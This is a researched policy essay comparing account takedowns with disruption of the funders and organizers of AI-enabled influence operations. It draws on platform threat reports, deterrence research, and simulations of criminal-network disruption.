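# Does Disrupting the Organizers of AI-Enabled Influence Operations Work Better Than Removing Their Accounts?

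## What does it mean to disrupt an operation's organizers, and what would count as success?

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate for a strategic goal, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments run them against audiences at home and abroad, and private firms sell them to clients, a trade known as influence-as-a-service. Operators usually use fake social media accounts, along with forged videos and websites that imitate real newspapers. An operation is AI-enabled when operators use generative AI for some of the work, such as writing, translating, planning or running accounts. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), documented 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and found AI in 147 of them (27%), up from 41 the year before. Its analysts do not watch every region or language, so the real totals are probably higher.

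Platforms mostly respond to influence operations by closing their accounts, which is called an account takedown. AI companies similarly close the accounts operators use to reach their models, which is called an AI account ban. Governments sometimes target the people who organize, pay for or supply the campaigns. Judging whether that works better requires knowing which part of an operation each measure affects and what change in the operation would count as success.

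### The layers of an operation

The funder of an influence operation is the state, company or client that pays for it. The funder often hires an organizer, a person or firm that plans and directs the work. The organizer employs workers (writers, video editors, people who run accounts) and gives them tools, which now include AI models. The workers buy or rent infrastructure, meaning web hosting, domain names, payment services and software, from infrastructure providers. They then open accounts and use them to try to reach an audience. "Orchestrator" is a convenient word for any funder, organizer or infrastructure provider an operation depends on, though the EEAS uses it only for states.

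Even a crude operation needs quite a few assets. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, start with the internet address and the email address or phone number that an operator needs to open an account. Their list also includes SIM cards, bank accounts, office buildings and the beanbags at one Russian troll farm. They divide an online operation into ten steps and argue that breaking any one step can disrupt part of the operation, and breaking many can disrupt it comprehensively.

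A case from June 2026 shows how little of this structure an outsider may see. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users produced short comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy and tariffs. One user called the social media accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which suggests they were employees with a supervisor. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts, and X appears to have suspended some of the linked accounts on its own initiative. These actions affected the operation's tools and accounts, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for, and whoever gave the orders presumably still has the staff.

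Each of the common countermeasures lands somewhere different:

| Countermeasure | Who carries it out | Layer it hits | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takedown | Social media platform | Accounts, and the audience attached to them | Staff, money, tools, hosting |
| AI account ban | AI company | Workers' tools | Social media accounts, staff, money |
| Domain seizure | Court or police | Infrastructure | Staff, money, the option of a new domain |
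| Sanctions | Government | Funder, organizer or infrastructure provider | Anyone the government did not list, and anyone beyond its reach |
| Indictment (a formal criminal charge) | Prosecutor | Organizer, sometimes named workers | The whole operation, if the accused stay out of reach |
| Cyber operation | Military or intelligence service | Workers' systems and infrastructure | The organization, which can repair or replace them |
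| Public exposure | Researchers, press, governments, companies | Credibility with the audience, and the organizer's secrecy | Everything material |

The EEAS compares the structure to a house of cards that collapses if its keystones are struck, but this is a hypothesis. The best reason to target organizers is that they can replace lost accounts, but not the other way around. However, a funder can also replace an organizer. Disrupting a higher layer therefore works better than disrupting a lower one only if nobody further up can quickly replace what was lost, and that has to be determined case by case.

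### Degrading and deterring

Degrading an operation means reducing its output, reach or running time. Deterrence means making people choose not to act because they fear the consequences. A sanction that freezes a contractor's bank account may degrade the contractor's work without deterring anyone. An indictment might deter other contractors even if it doesn't interrupt the current operation.

*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, makes a related distinction between tactical and strategic disruption. (FIMI is the EU's abbreviation for foreign information manipulation and interference.) Tactical disruption curbs the spread of content in the short term, mostly through platforms, while strategic disruption targets the actors themselves in the hope of deterring them. Colley acknowledges that the two overlap, because rebuilding after a takedown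 also uses up some of the operator's resources. He found hardly any research on how either affects an adversary's decisions. He also doubts that hostile states will ever give up influence operations entirely, since running them online is so easy, and thinks it more realistic to persuade them to prioritize other targets. That would be a success for the country that escapes, but not for the new target.

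Criminologists distinguish three ways that punishment can reduce crime. Specific deterrence discourages the person punished from offending again, general deterrence discourages everyone else through the threat of punishment, and incapacitation prevents the crimes a prisoner would have committed if free. In *Deterrence*, a review of this research, Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment.

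Among the studies Nagin found most convincing, a randomized trial on unpaid court fines showed that the imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay, was a powerful incentive to pay. Another found that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened some repeat offenders with 25 years or more, cut arrests in the affected group by about 20%, at a cost that probably far exceeded the benefit. A third found that offending in Florida did not fall detectably at 18, when much harsher adult penalties begin. Nagin adds that the consequence has to be unpleasant enough to matter, though it need not be draconian, a condition people often omit when they quote the certainty finding.

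The effects are also modest. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) cites one study in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use, and another in which a publicized crackdown on drunk driving worked until drivers noticed that their chance of being caught was still low. It also cites an estimate that a risk below roughly 30% has little or no effect on behaviour.

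Nobody ran these studies on propaganda contractors or state agencies, so their lesson should be applied to them with care, and it does not obviously favour going after organizers. A fake account that behaves like one has a fair chance of being closed, but closure is a mild penalty. An indictment threatens severe punishment, but a defendant who stays at home in a friendly country is unlikely to be arrested. Sanctions may deter somewhat better because they take effect without an arrest. The EEAS counts about 150 people and entities that the EU has sanctioned for information manipulation under its main Ukraine-related regime, and more than 50 under a newer regime on Russian destabilization. But deterrence depends on how likely organizers think they are to be sanctioned, and nobody outside knows that. Tyler also notes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but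 less well for expressive ones. If that carries over, a firm that sells influence for profit should be easier to deter than a state service pursuing a national aim.

An operation can survive disruption through displacement or replacement. Displacement shifts the same activity to another time, place, platform or method. Replacement fills the role of a removed account, person or supplier with another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes an offender moving to another street, which is displacement, from a new dealer taking over the old corner, which is replacement. Replacement is the bigger concern when targeting organizers. Tyler cites an estimate that imprisoning offenders cuts the general crime rate by only about 6%, because someone else usually takes up the opportunity.

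Displacement is less common than people tend to assume, at least for offline crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* draws on a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. The review found displacement in 26% of the 572 instances where evaluators had looked for it, and benefits spilling over to untargeted places or crimes in 27%. When crime did move to another place, less tended to move than was prevented.

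Displacement may be worse online. The same guide reports that career offenders displace more than casual ones, and that people move most readily to nearby, familiar opportunities. The staff of an influence operation are professionals who can easily switch platforms. Some displacement also goes undetected because offenders move to places where nobody collects data. This is a serious problem online, where each platform has data mainly on its own accounts.

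### Innes's case for a temporary effect

Innes (2020), in *Using Criminology to Counter Influence Operations*, applied these ideas to influence operations under three headings: disrupt, displace and deter. By disruption he means making an adversary spend more effort, and takedowns already do some of that. Innes thinks platforms often carry them out at the wrong moment. He argues that investigators should watch accounts and map their connections rather than close them on discovery, then close them when it would do the most damage, above all before an important vote. Investigators can use what they learn to close more accounts when the operators try to rebuild. A known deception keeps running in the meantime, and Innes accepts that this is a hard practical and ethical judgment.

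His argument about displacement applies more directly to organizers. Some analysts dismissed a US Cyber Command operation against a Russian troll farm around the 2018 midterm elections as an annoyance that would deter no one in the long run. Innes replied that a temporary effect at an especially sensitive time is an important victory, even if the activity later resumes. This seems right, since an action that fails completely as deterrence can still succeed if it moves the activity from the week before an election to the month after.

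The value of a polling-day blackout does depend on the harm being concentrated in that week. According to the EEAS, Russian operations against elections in 2025 followed a pattern: they attacked particular leaders months ahead, focused on domestic quarrels during the campaign, and attacked the integrity of the vote only in the last weeks. A blackout on polling day would miss most of that.

Innes was more pessimistic about deterrence. He did not think the platforms' work was a sufficient general deterrent, because operations seemed to be coming from more and more countries despite continued takedowns. That is weak evidence, because investigators were also getting better at finding operations, and no one knows how many would have appeared without the takedowns.

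### Output, reach and effect

The easiest effect of a countermeasure to count is a change in output, the number of posts, articles or videos. But output can be nearly useless as a measure of success, because halving the output of an operation that nobody reads achieves very little. The EEAS estimates that Operation Overload, a campaign aligned with Russian interests, produced more than 700 videos in 2025. Yet it judged that only one of the operations it tracked, Storm-1516, could draw engagement from real users and enter genuine debates.

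Reach is harder to measure. The best-known tool is *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), which sorts operations by how far their content travels beyond where the operators placed it.

| Category | What happens | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the first community | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017: 15,000 tweets in minutes, then nothing within a couple of hours |
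| Two | Spread on one platform, or presence on several without spread | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network with hundreds of accounts on three platforms that reacted mainly to each other |
| Three | Spread among several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media pick it up | Russian troll accounts' tweets embedded in a *Los Angeles Times* article |
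| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating false claims about Syrian rescue workers |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The 2016 hack and leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

OpenAI placed the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign in Category One. Because ratings can change over time, the scale is useful for comparing an operation before and after a disruption. Nimmo rates Russia's Internet Research Agency, the troll farm behind much of the 2016 activity, at the level of policy impact in late 2016 and at limited spread on a single platform by October 2019. The ratings alone do not establish what caused the decline.

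Nimmo built the scale because he thought investigators could not measure changes in opinion while an operation was running. They rarely know what the operators wanted, and many other things affect opinion on large subjects. The figure of 126 million Americans who might have seen the Russian agency's Facebook content showed only that the operation was big. In May 2016 the same agency organized two opposing rallies in Houston and invited people to bring firearms to one of them. Fewer than a dozen people attended that rally, and about 60 came to oppose them. Nimmo still rates it Category Six because the scale measures potential impact, and the risk of violence would have made it urgent for anyone who spotted it beforehand.

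AI further limits the scale's usefulness. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fits poorly where operators use AI personas to build relationships inside a community. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a firm selling influence-as-a-service had used Anthropic's Claude model to run such personas for clients. An operation like this could matter a good deal without ever leaving Category One.

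Ideally, success would be measured by the effect on what people think or do. The think tank SKEMA Publika argues in *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) that influence can be assessed rigorously only as a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened without the operation. Almost no one has that comparison for an influence operation, let alone for a countermeasure, so most judgments about countermeasures rest on the operation's output, its reach where someone has recorded it, and how long it stayed down.

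### A simple measure of running time

The last of these lends itself to arithmetic. Suppose an operation works for W days between disruptions and needs R days to recover from each one. The share of the time it is running is

W / (W + R)

R, the share of time an operation runs, is a rough measure of resilience, the ability to absorb a loss and reorganize. The following figures are invented to illustrate it. If accounts last 20 days and the operators replace them in 1 day, the operation runs 20/21 of the time, or 95%. If instead the organizer is disrupted after every 730 days of work and needs 182 days to recover, the operation runs 730/912 of the time, or 80%. On average, the operation loses about 17 days a year to account takedowns in the first case and about 73 to disruptions of its organizer in the second.

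The comparison depends on R, the time the organizer takes to recover. If recovery took about 36 days rather than 182, the two approaches would be equally effective, and anything that speeds recovery, as generative AI may, reduces the advantage of disrupting organizers. With a 182-day recovery, disrupting the organizer once every ten years would still match the takedowns. The two approaches can also be combined. If their interruptions are independent, the shares of time the operation runs under each approach multiply, so under both it runs about 76% of the time.

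The formula treats an operation as either active or inactive, but a damaged one usually continues at reduced capacity. It also gives a day in August the same weight as the day before an election. Because it covers only one operation, it misses any rival who takes over the contract and any potential imitator who is deterred.

The largest omission is the audience. A replacement account may be posting within a day, but it starts with no followers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new account needs 10 of its 20 days to find any readers. The operation then reaches people on only 10 of every 21 days, or 48% of the time, which makes frequent takedowns look far better than disrupting the organizer, at 80%. This holds only for operations that depend on followers. An operation that buys advertisements or replies to other people's popular posts loses much less when its accounts are removed.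 An organizer who returns after six months may still have the old accounts and their followers if no platform has closed them.

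## What do account takedowns achieve, and where do they fail?

How far a takedown sets an operation back depends on how early the platform acts and how easily the operators come back. Outsiders struggle to judge either, because most of what they know about takedowns comes from the companies that carry them out.

### How Meta finds and removes a network

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes detailed reports on its takedowns, so its procedure is the easiest to describe. Its rules prohibit what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people about who is behind them. The rule applies regardless of content, so a network of fake personas that shares only accurate news still breaks it.

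Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes one investigation that grew out of a wider inquiry into suspicious activity in a region, and another that began with information from a different company. Investigators look for links between accounts, using technical traces and similar behaviour. Behaviour matters a good deal because skilled operators use clean devices and proxy servers to hide where they are. Meta then removes the network, and its staff and automated systems watch for attempts to return. Meta may also share its findings. After it told OpenAI about one Russian network, OpenAI found and removed activity from the same network on its own services.

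In a recent Iranian case, Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Facebook Pages that mainly targeted Americans. A small core of accounts, which Meta calls creators, posed as people with elaborate backstories, such as an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. Each had several AI-generated photographs. A larger group of simpler accounts liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts to make them look popular. The creators also reposted and tagged well-known pro-Palestinian voices, probably to get real influencers to share their posts in return.

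According to The Record's *Iranian influence operation using fake personas to deceive US Instagram users disrupted* (2026), the operation began on X in 2024, spread to Meta's platforms in the summer of 2025 and lasted there until late that year. By then about 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, but real users hardly engaged with them. Its two Facebook Pages had about 15 followers.

Most of Meta's case summaries report how many accounts and Pages it removed, how many accounts followed them, how much the operators spent on advertising, where they were and whom they targeted. Meta also publishes technical indicators that other investigators can search for. It reveals much less about how it detects operations, presumably because operators read the reports too. Goldstein (2024), in *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, points out that outside researchers cannot see what the automated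 filters flag. Attribution can also be vague. When Meta linked a network in Lebanon to people at two media outlets, one Lebanese and one registered in Britain, readers could not tell whether it meant junior staff or the chief executive. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to go after organizers, because sanctions and indictments have to name someone.

### Who still publishes reports

Meta lists its first takedown report as September 2017. It began reporting monthly in 2020, quarterly in 2022 and twice a year in 2026. Its latest report, the *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), came out in August and mostly covers the first half of the year, so the public may wait seven months to learn of a network that Meta removed in January.

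Google still issues quarterly bulletins, but as of late May Microsoft had published no new report on influence operations since March, according to asym-intel's newsletter *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor* (2026). TikTok has also published lists of covert networks it removed. X announced a takedown in the summer of 2026, its first public one in years, but gave few details beyond a total of about 200,000 accounts. The discussion below therefore relies mostly on Meta's reports, and other platforms may well do better or worse.

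### Does early removal keep audiences small?

Meta argues that catching a network early stops it from building a real audience. The Iranian case fits that claim, and its aftermath is stronger evidence because it shows the same operators before and after a takedown. They quickly tried to return to Instagram, but Meta observed that they had given up on elaborate personas. The new accounts almost exclusively commented on other people's posts. Some tried to hijack conversations about protests inside Iran, while others posed as Americans and sat idle, probably in reserve. Meta's automated systems caught some of the accounts, and its staff removed the rest.

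The operation looks weakened, but its shift towards Iranian protests may have had more to do with events in Iran than with Meta's actions. Meta also could do nothing about the accounts on X, where the operation started.

The threat of removal can also limit an operation's reach before a platform closes any accounts. Goldstein describes an Indian network whose operators befriended users and then let only friends see the accounts, probably to avoid detection. An Iranian network linked to websites accessible only through Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. Such precautions make an operation harder to catch but also shrink its potential audience, a benefit that can't be measured by counting closed accounts.

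Goldstein suggests that Meta's reports may deter people who would suffer if the public learned they ran fake accounts. A military probably has less to fear from exposure. In March 2026, Meta attributed a network aimed at Pakistanis to the public relations wing of Pakistan's armed forces, seven years after reporting another campaign linked to the Pakistani state.

The harder problem with Meta's argument is that many operations fail without a takedown. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterm elections on Twitter (now X). She worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed networks after platforms had removed them. The six networks produced 705,864 tweets, and 592,333 of them (84%) received no likes even while the accounts were still open. The Chinese accounts that X announced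 in 2026 also had essentially no audience, according to a reconstruction by the Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill. X may have been quietly closing some of those accounts all along, but a small audience at the time of removal is still weak evidence that the removal kept it small.

Meta also catches some networks late. The table gives six of the networks in its two 2026 reports.

| Where the operators were, and their targets | Facebook and Instagram accounts removed | Pages removed | Followers of the Pages | Followers of the Instagram accounts |
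|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran; United States | 302 | 2 | 15 | 41,000 |
| Pakistan; Pakistan | 37 | 8 | 64,000 | 5,000 |
| France and Spain; France and seven African countries | 14 | 24 | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Israel; France, Britain, Iran and others | 1,259 | 4 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Iran; Nigeria, South Africa and others | 34 | 13 | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia; Armenia and Armenians abroad | 38 | 13 | 9,600 | 10,400 |

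Some of the followers may be fake. Even so, the number of accounts in a network is a poor measure of its audience. The network in France and Spain had only 14 accounts, yet its Pages had by far the largest following. Its operators were freelancers, probably working for Russians, and they spent about $21,400 on advertising. They first ran patriotic but non-political ads, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising, and then posted political content to the people those ads had attracted.

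### How operators come back

The most detailed evidence of an operation outliving a takedown comes from Turkey. In June 2020 Twitter published data on 7,340 accounts and almost 37 million tweets that it attributed to the ruling party, the AKP. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) investigated whether the operation was still running. They picked 13 live accounts that had exchanged retweets and mentions with the removed ones and posted similar material, then collected the 13 accounts' followers and the accounts they followed. They excluded President Erdoğan and everyone he followed, who appeared to be real politicians and organizations, and kept only accounts created in 2020, which left 7,973.

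Some of these could simply have been AKP supporters, so the researchers looked for further signs. By December 2021 Twitter had suspended 2,454 of the accounts, or 31%. The researchers also trained a language model to tell the removed accounts from ordinary Turkish users, and it classed 79% of the suspended accounts it could assess as propaganda accounts. However, about a third of the accounts it flagged in that test belonged to ordinary users. Another 169 of the new accounts looked like direct successors to removed ones, because they had either nearly the same username or a similar username along with a matching display name, a similar profile or shared contacts.

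The operators had prepared for their accounts to be closed. Some ran a main account, a second one for retweeting and a third as a backup, and named them in their profiles so that followers knew where to go next. One profile read, "you close it, I will make a new account". Many belonged to groups that retweeted each other and marked their names with the same emoji. They also posted "follow trains", lists of accounts they urged followers to follow. In January 2020, when the old and new accounts briefly overlapped, the old ones interacted with the new ones 530 times, mostly by retweeting them.

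This weakens the best argument for takedowns, which is that a replacement account starts without an audience. A well-organized network can direct its existing audience to a new account.

Merhi and colleagues also counted 915 accounts that openly declared a role or a group and 10,636 that did not. When they deleted the 915 from a map of the network, the average number of steps between two accounts rose only from 3.53 to 3.63. They took this as evidence that the other, more discreet accounts held the network together and could withstand a shutdown.

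The evidence for a backbone is weak. The 915 were only 8% of the accounts, and the map included accounts that Twitter had already removed. Deleting the 915 also cut links by 22%, compared with about 15% for deleting the same number at random, so the conspicuous accounts apparently mattered more than most.

The researchers admit that they could not reliably separate operators from sincere supporters, and that a different set of 13 starting accounts would have led them to a different network. They also did not measure whether the rebuilt network reached as many people as the old one. They have a good case that the operation survived, but they do not know how much the takedown weakened it.

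The AKP had recruited a social media team of about 6,000 young members in 2013, and closing accounts did not remove those people. This seems to favour targeting whoever directed them. But Merhi and colleagues also cite interviews with self-described members of this troll army, which suggest that the trolling was less centralized than people generally thought, so there may not have been one organizer whose loss would have stopped it.

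Not all operators elsewhere rebuild this way. The same method found 151 direct successors between two sets of Chinese accounts that Twitter released, but only 3 between two Russian sets. The second Russian set had only 416 accounts, though, and the Russians may have chosen less recognizable names.

### Displacement to other platforms and methods

Operators can also move to other platforms. Platforms mostly decide for themselves how hard to look for fake accounts, and Goldstein argues that this gives operators a reason to build up accounts wherever they are least likely to get caught. DiResta's group at Stanford found 81 accounts linked to China that were still active on X after Meta had identified them.

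Meta acknowledges in its August report that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." The main example from influence operations is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for websites that imitate real news outlets. Meta first reported on it in 2022. After years of removals, the people behind it have moved from a single high-volume campaign to several smaller ones, with targets that include Armenia, Moldova and the United States.

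Meta considers this a partial success because constant pressure forces the operators to adapt and, in its view, lowers the quality of their work. Its own description of the new campaigns makes the claim about quality hard to accept. The original campaign ran crude ads that built no audience, and Meta's systems blocked most of them before anyone saw them. Meta says the offshoots have more varied content and more flexible targeting, and that several have gathered thousands of followers. The pressure may have pushed the operators from a failing method to one that works somewhat better.

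Replacement accounts are also easy to get. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to be sold once they were old enough to look genuine. Meta reported them under fraud and did not tie them to influence operations, but some of the fake profiles in the French and Spanish network also seem to have come from account farms.

Meta argues that addressing these operations at their root requires governments, which can investigate and prosecute. Meta has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, and its August report gives a reason to be cautious about relying on governments. Spyware vendors came back under new names and through subsidiaries after governments sanctioned them or others sued them, so organizers can evidently replace a company as well as an account.

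### What a simulated takedown can show

The clearest figures in favour of closing carefully chosen accounts come from a simulation. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023. They identified 541 accounts in 11 groups whose members posted so similarly that they were probably coordinating. Several groups looked like ordinary activism, including one that copied out a Quaker lobby's call for a ceasefire. Of the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted, the researchers judged 12 misleading, and all 12 came from three of the groups.

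The misleading posts drew 237 retweets from 178 accounts. The researchers ranked these accounts by how many of the retweets each had made and deleted the most active first. Deleting 9 accounts, or 5%, removed 18.6% of the retweets and all the coordinated amplification of 5 of the 12 posts. Deleting 30 accounts removed 37.1% of the retweets, but no further post lost all its coordinated amplification.

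The returns from closing accounts fall quickly because only 31 accounts had retweeted more than one of the posts. Once those are closed, each further closure removes only one retweet. Removing half the retweets would take about 60 closures, and removing all of them would take 178.

The result for whole posts is also narrower than it sounds. Eight of the top nine accounts appear to be the entire membership of one small group, so closing them would silence it. That group had retweeted the same five posts falsely accusing Al Jazeera of staging footage of dead bodies. A much larger group of 143 accounts backed posts blaming Israel for the explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, a claim that investigators still dispute, and none of those posts lost all its support.

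Moreover, the simulation counts only retweets by the coordinated accounts. A post falsely claiming that Shani Louk, a kidnapped woman, had been found alive in hospital received 691 retweets in the dataset, 44 of them from one coordinated group. Without the group it would still have had 647, or fewer if some of those came from people who saw the post because of the group.

The simulation also required knowing in advance which posts were misleading. The researchers then tried ranking accounts by how much they amplified all 191 posts, which is closer to what a platform could do. With that ranking, closing up to 30 accounts removed far fewer of the misleading retweets and fully suppressed none of the 12 posts. The busiest accounts were mostly promoting advocacy.

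Even the version with full knowledge relies on hindsight. It ranks accounts by their misleading retweets and then deletes those same retweets, as though the platform had acted before they were posted. It also assumes that the network doesn't change, so nobody opens a replacement account, changes tactics or moves to Telegram.

Replacement accounts alone could erase most of the reduction. Suppose, using the invented figures from the running-time example, that operators replace each closed account within a day and that each new account lasts 20 days. The 18.6% cut would then apply on only 1 day in every 21, for an average of under 1%. If nobody replaced the accounts, the full 18.6% cut would last. The actual reduction is presumably somewhere in between, and only a real takedown could show where. Elmas and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe their percentages as illustrative.

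They also found no single hub whose removal would have disabled all the groups. Anyone trying to stop the activity by targeting organizers would have had to find a separate organizer for each group, if it had one.

### Why takedown counts cannot prove success

A takedown count includes only what a platform caught. Removing ten networks would be an excellent result if there were twelve but a poor one if there were a hundred. The count also rises when investigators improve or operators become more active, and nobody outside the company can tell which has happened.

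Taking down more fake accounts does not necessarily mean that fewer remain. Meta (2026) acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, while its estimate of the fake share of daily users rose from about 4% to 5%. Most fake accounts have nothing to do with influence operations, but no comparable estimate of the accounts that takedowns miss seems to exist for influence operations.

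A fall in activity is also hard to interpret. In late January 2026, Doppelganger's daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped for more than a month. Meta offered no explanation. The campaign returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. An analyst who looked only at February might have concluded that the takedowns had stopped the campaign.

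The companies also assess their own work. Meta decides which networks count, how to describe them and whether its pressure has lowered their quality. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, provides a rare outside check. For *Potential State-Backed Influence Campaigns Under Scrutiny in Iran Case*, it chose two cases to examine how Meta treats posts that may belong to state-backed campaigns. But this kind of review starts from individual posts, so it is unlikely to establish whether removing a whole network worked.

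Independent researchers used to do more to check platforms' claims. Platforms often gave them data on removed networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. DiResta recalls that her team's evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes did not. She concluded that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

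Stanford has since closed the observatory under political pressure, and X has largely stopped taking part in the industry's information sharing. Meta still gives vetted researchers access to formerly public content from networks it has removed. But by late 2024 it seemed to have cut back on showing researchers networks before removing them, and Goldstein thinks their behaviour is easier to study at that stage. The Turkish study would be hard to repeat on X today, because it relied on Twitter's published archive and on bulk access for academics that the company later withdrew.

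People can misuse a platform's figures when outsiders cannot check them, as happened after X's 2026 announcement. Only about 200 of the 200,000 accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, and X did not disclose how much engagement they received or what the other 199,800 were doing. DiResta reports that politicians were soon citing all 200,000 as proof that China had manufactured the opposition to data centres in the United States.

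## Does removing central figures weaken criminal networks?

Criminal networks are the best-documented test of whether removing important people works. Police have been arresting organizers for much longer than governments have been sanctioning propaganda firms. Researchers can also use wiretaps and court files to see who worked with whom in criminal groups, but platforms rarely give them that information about influence operations. However, much of the research consists of simulations, and the results depend heavily on whether researchers assume the people left behind can make new contacts.

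### How researchers map a network and choose targets

Researchers use police or court records to map a criminal network, with each person as a point and each recorded meeting, phone call or joint crime as a line, called a tie. They then look for the people whose removal would weaken the network most. They can rank people by position, using measures such as degree and betweenness. A person's degree is their number of ties. Their betweenness is how often they lie on the shortest path between two others, so it is high for brokers, who link people with no direct contact. Researchers can also look for people with scarce skills or resources, such as someone who can tamper with the electricity supply for illegal cannabis growers.

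None of these methods necessarily finds the boss. Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd (2025), in *The Game is the Game*, conclude from earlier research that key players are often middle-ranking people who coordinate day-to-day tasks. Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022), in *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, labelled the roles of people named in a court order against two Sicilian Mafia clans. Four bosses appear among the 101 people in the records of meetings, and none among the 100 people in the records of phone calls, so an investigator who had only the wiretaps could not have found a boss by ranking the people in them.

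Data on covert networks are also often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable, according to Lambiotte (2025). Catlin and colleagues say gaps tend to affect people at the edges more than those at the centre, so a few missing ties may not change who ranks as most central. But rankings can go out of date. When Catlin and colleagues followed one drug network for two years, some people stayed central throughout and others were important only for a while.

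### A broker between two groups

A small example shows why brokers are attractive targets and why removing them can have less effect than expected. Suppose there are two groups of four people, and everyone in each group knows each other. A ninth person, the broker, knows one member of each group. The broker has only two ties, fewer than anyone else, but connects all 16 pairs of people from different groups, so the broker's betweenness is 16. The broker's two contacts each score 15, and the other six people score 0.

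| Situation | Largest connected group | Average steps from a member of one group to a member of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Broker in place | 9 | 3.5 |
| Broker removed | 4 | No path |
| The broker's two contacts start working together | 8 | 2.5 |

The two contacts have the most ties, but arresting one of them would have left a connected group of 5, so choosing by betweenness gives the better target. But a single new tie undoes most of the damage and leaves the two groups closer together than before.

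The usual measure, the size of the largest connected group, does not measure output. In the example, two crews of four that have lost touch may both go on growing cannabis. A tie also doesn't show what the broker did. If the broker held the money or vouched for strangers, the two contacts may not be able to replace that by dealing directly with each other.

### Simulations in which nobody rebuilds

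The Sicilian records come from Operation Montagna, a police investigation of two clans that had infiltrated public works contracts between 2003 and 2007. *Disrupting Resilient Criminal Networks Through Data Analysis* (Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues, 2020) turns them into two networks, one with 256 ties based on meetings and the other with 124 ties based on phone calls. Only 47 people appear in both. The researchers deleted people in order of importance, either one at a time to imitate single arrests or five at a time to imitate a raid. Of the four rankings they tried, betweenness worked best. Removing less than 5% of the members, or about five people, cut the largest connected group by 70%.

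In the simulation, raids did no better than single arrests, which is odd because raids are meant to leave people no time to regroup. The researchers attribute this to their data, which do not record how people re-established contact after arrests, so nobody in the simulation regroups after a single arrest either.

Ficara and colleagues tested seven strategies on the same two maps. Removing people by their position in the network broke up both networks by about the twentieth removal. Removing them by role was mostly little better than removing people at random. The exception was removing caporegimes, the captains who run crews of soldiers for the family, which worked about as well as targeting by position. That fits the idea that middle managers are the people worth removing.

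Darmadi, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, added to the same exercise the distance from each target's home to the nearest police headquarters, treating greater distance as a drawback. Targeting the most central people broke up the network but meant covering more distance, and other selections did about as much damage with less. They placed the suspects and the headquarters at random, so the distances are invented.

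These three studies agree, but they all use the same police operation, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three. They also assume that police can remove exactly the people the ranking recommends. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) checks that assumption against real raids in Brazil, between 2014 and 2016, on a child abuse ring that used a dark web forum. Only 7.4% of the forum's users shared relevant material. Police would have had to target about 60% of this core to break its connections completely, and the arrests they made damaged the network about as much as random removals would have.

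### Simulations in which the survivors adapt

Dutch police raided thousands of cannabis farms every year, but the networks behind them survived. According to Bloemink (2024), the police asked Peter Sloot, a professor of complex systems in Amsterdam, to work out why. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot combined police intelligence from 2008 to 2012 with arrest records from the same region, kept only the people involved in growing cannabis, and mapped who did what.

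The researchers simulated five strategies for removing people from the network. Two chose targets by position, two by role or skill, and one at random. After each removal, people who had lost a contact looked for a replacement under one of three rules, which favoured well-connected candidates, candidates close to them in the network, or nobody in particular. According to Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), a government summary of the study, none of the strategies disrupted the network effectively, and some left it more efficient than before. Even targeting people the researchers had identified as hard to replace, such as coordinators, owners of shops selling growing equipment, and specialists who rigged the electricity, was ineffective.

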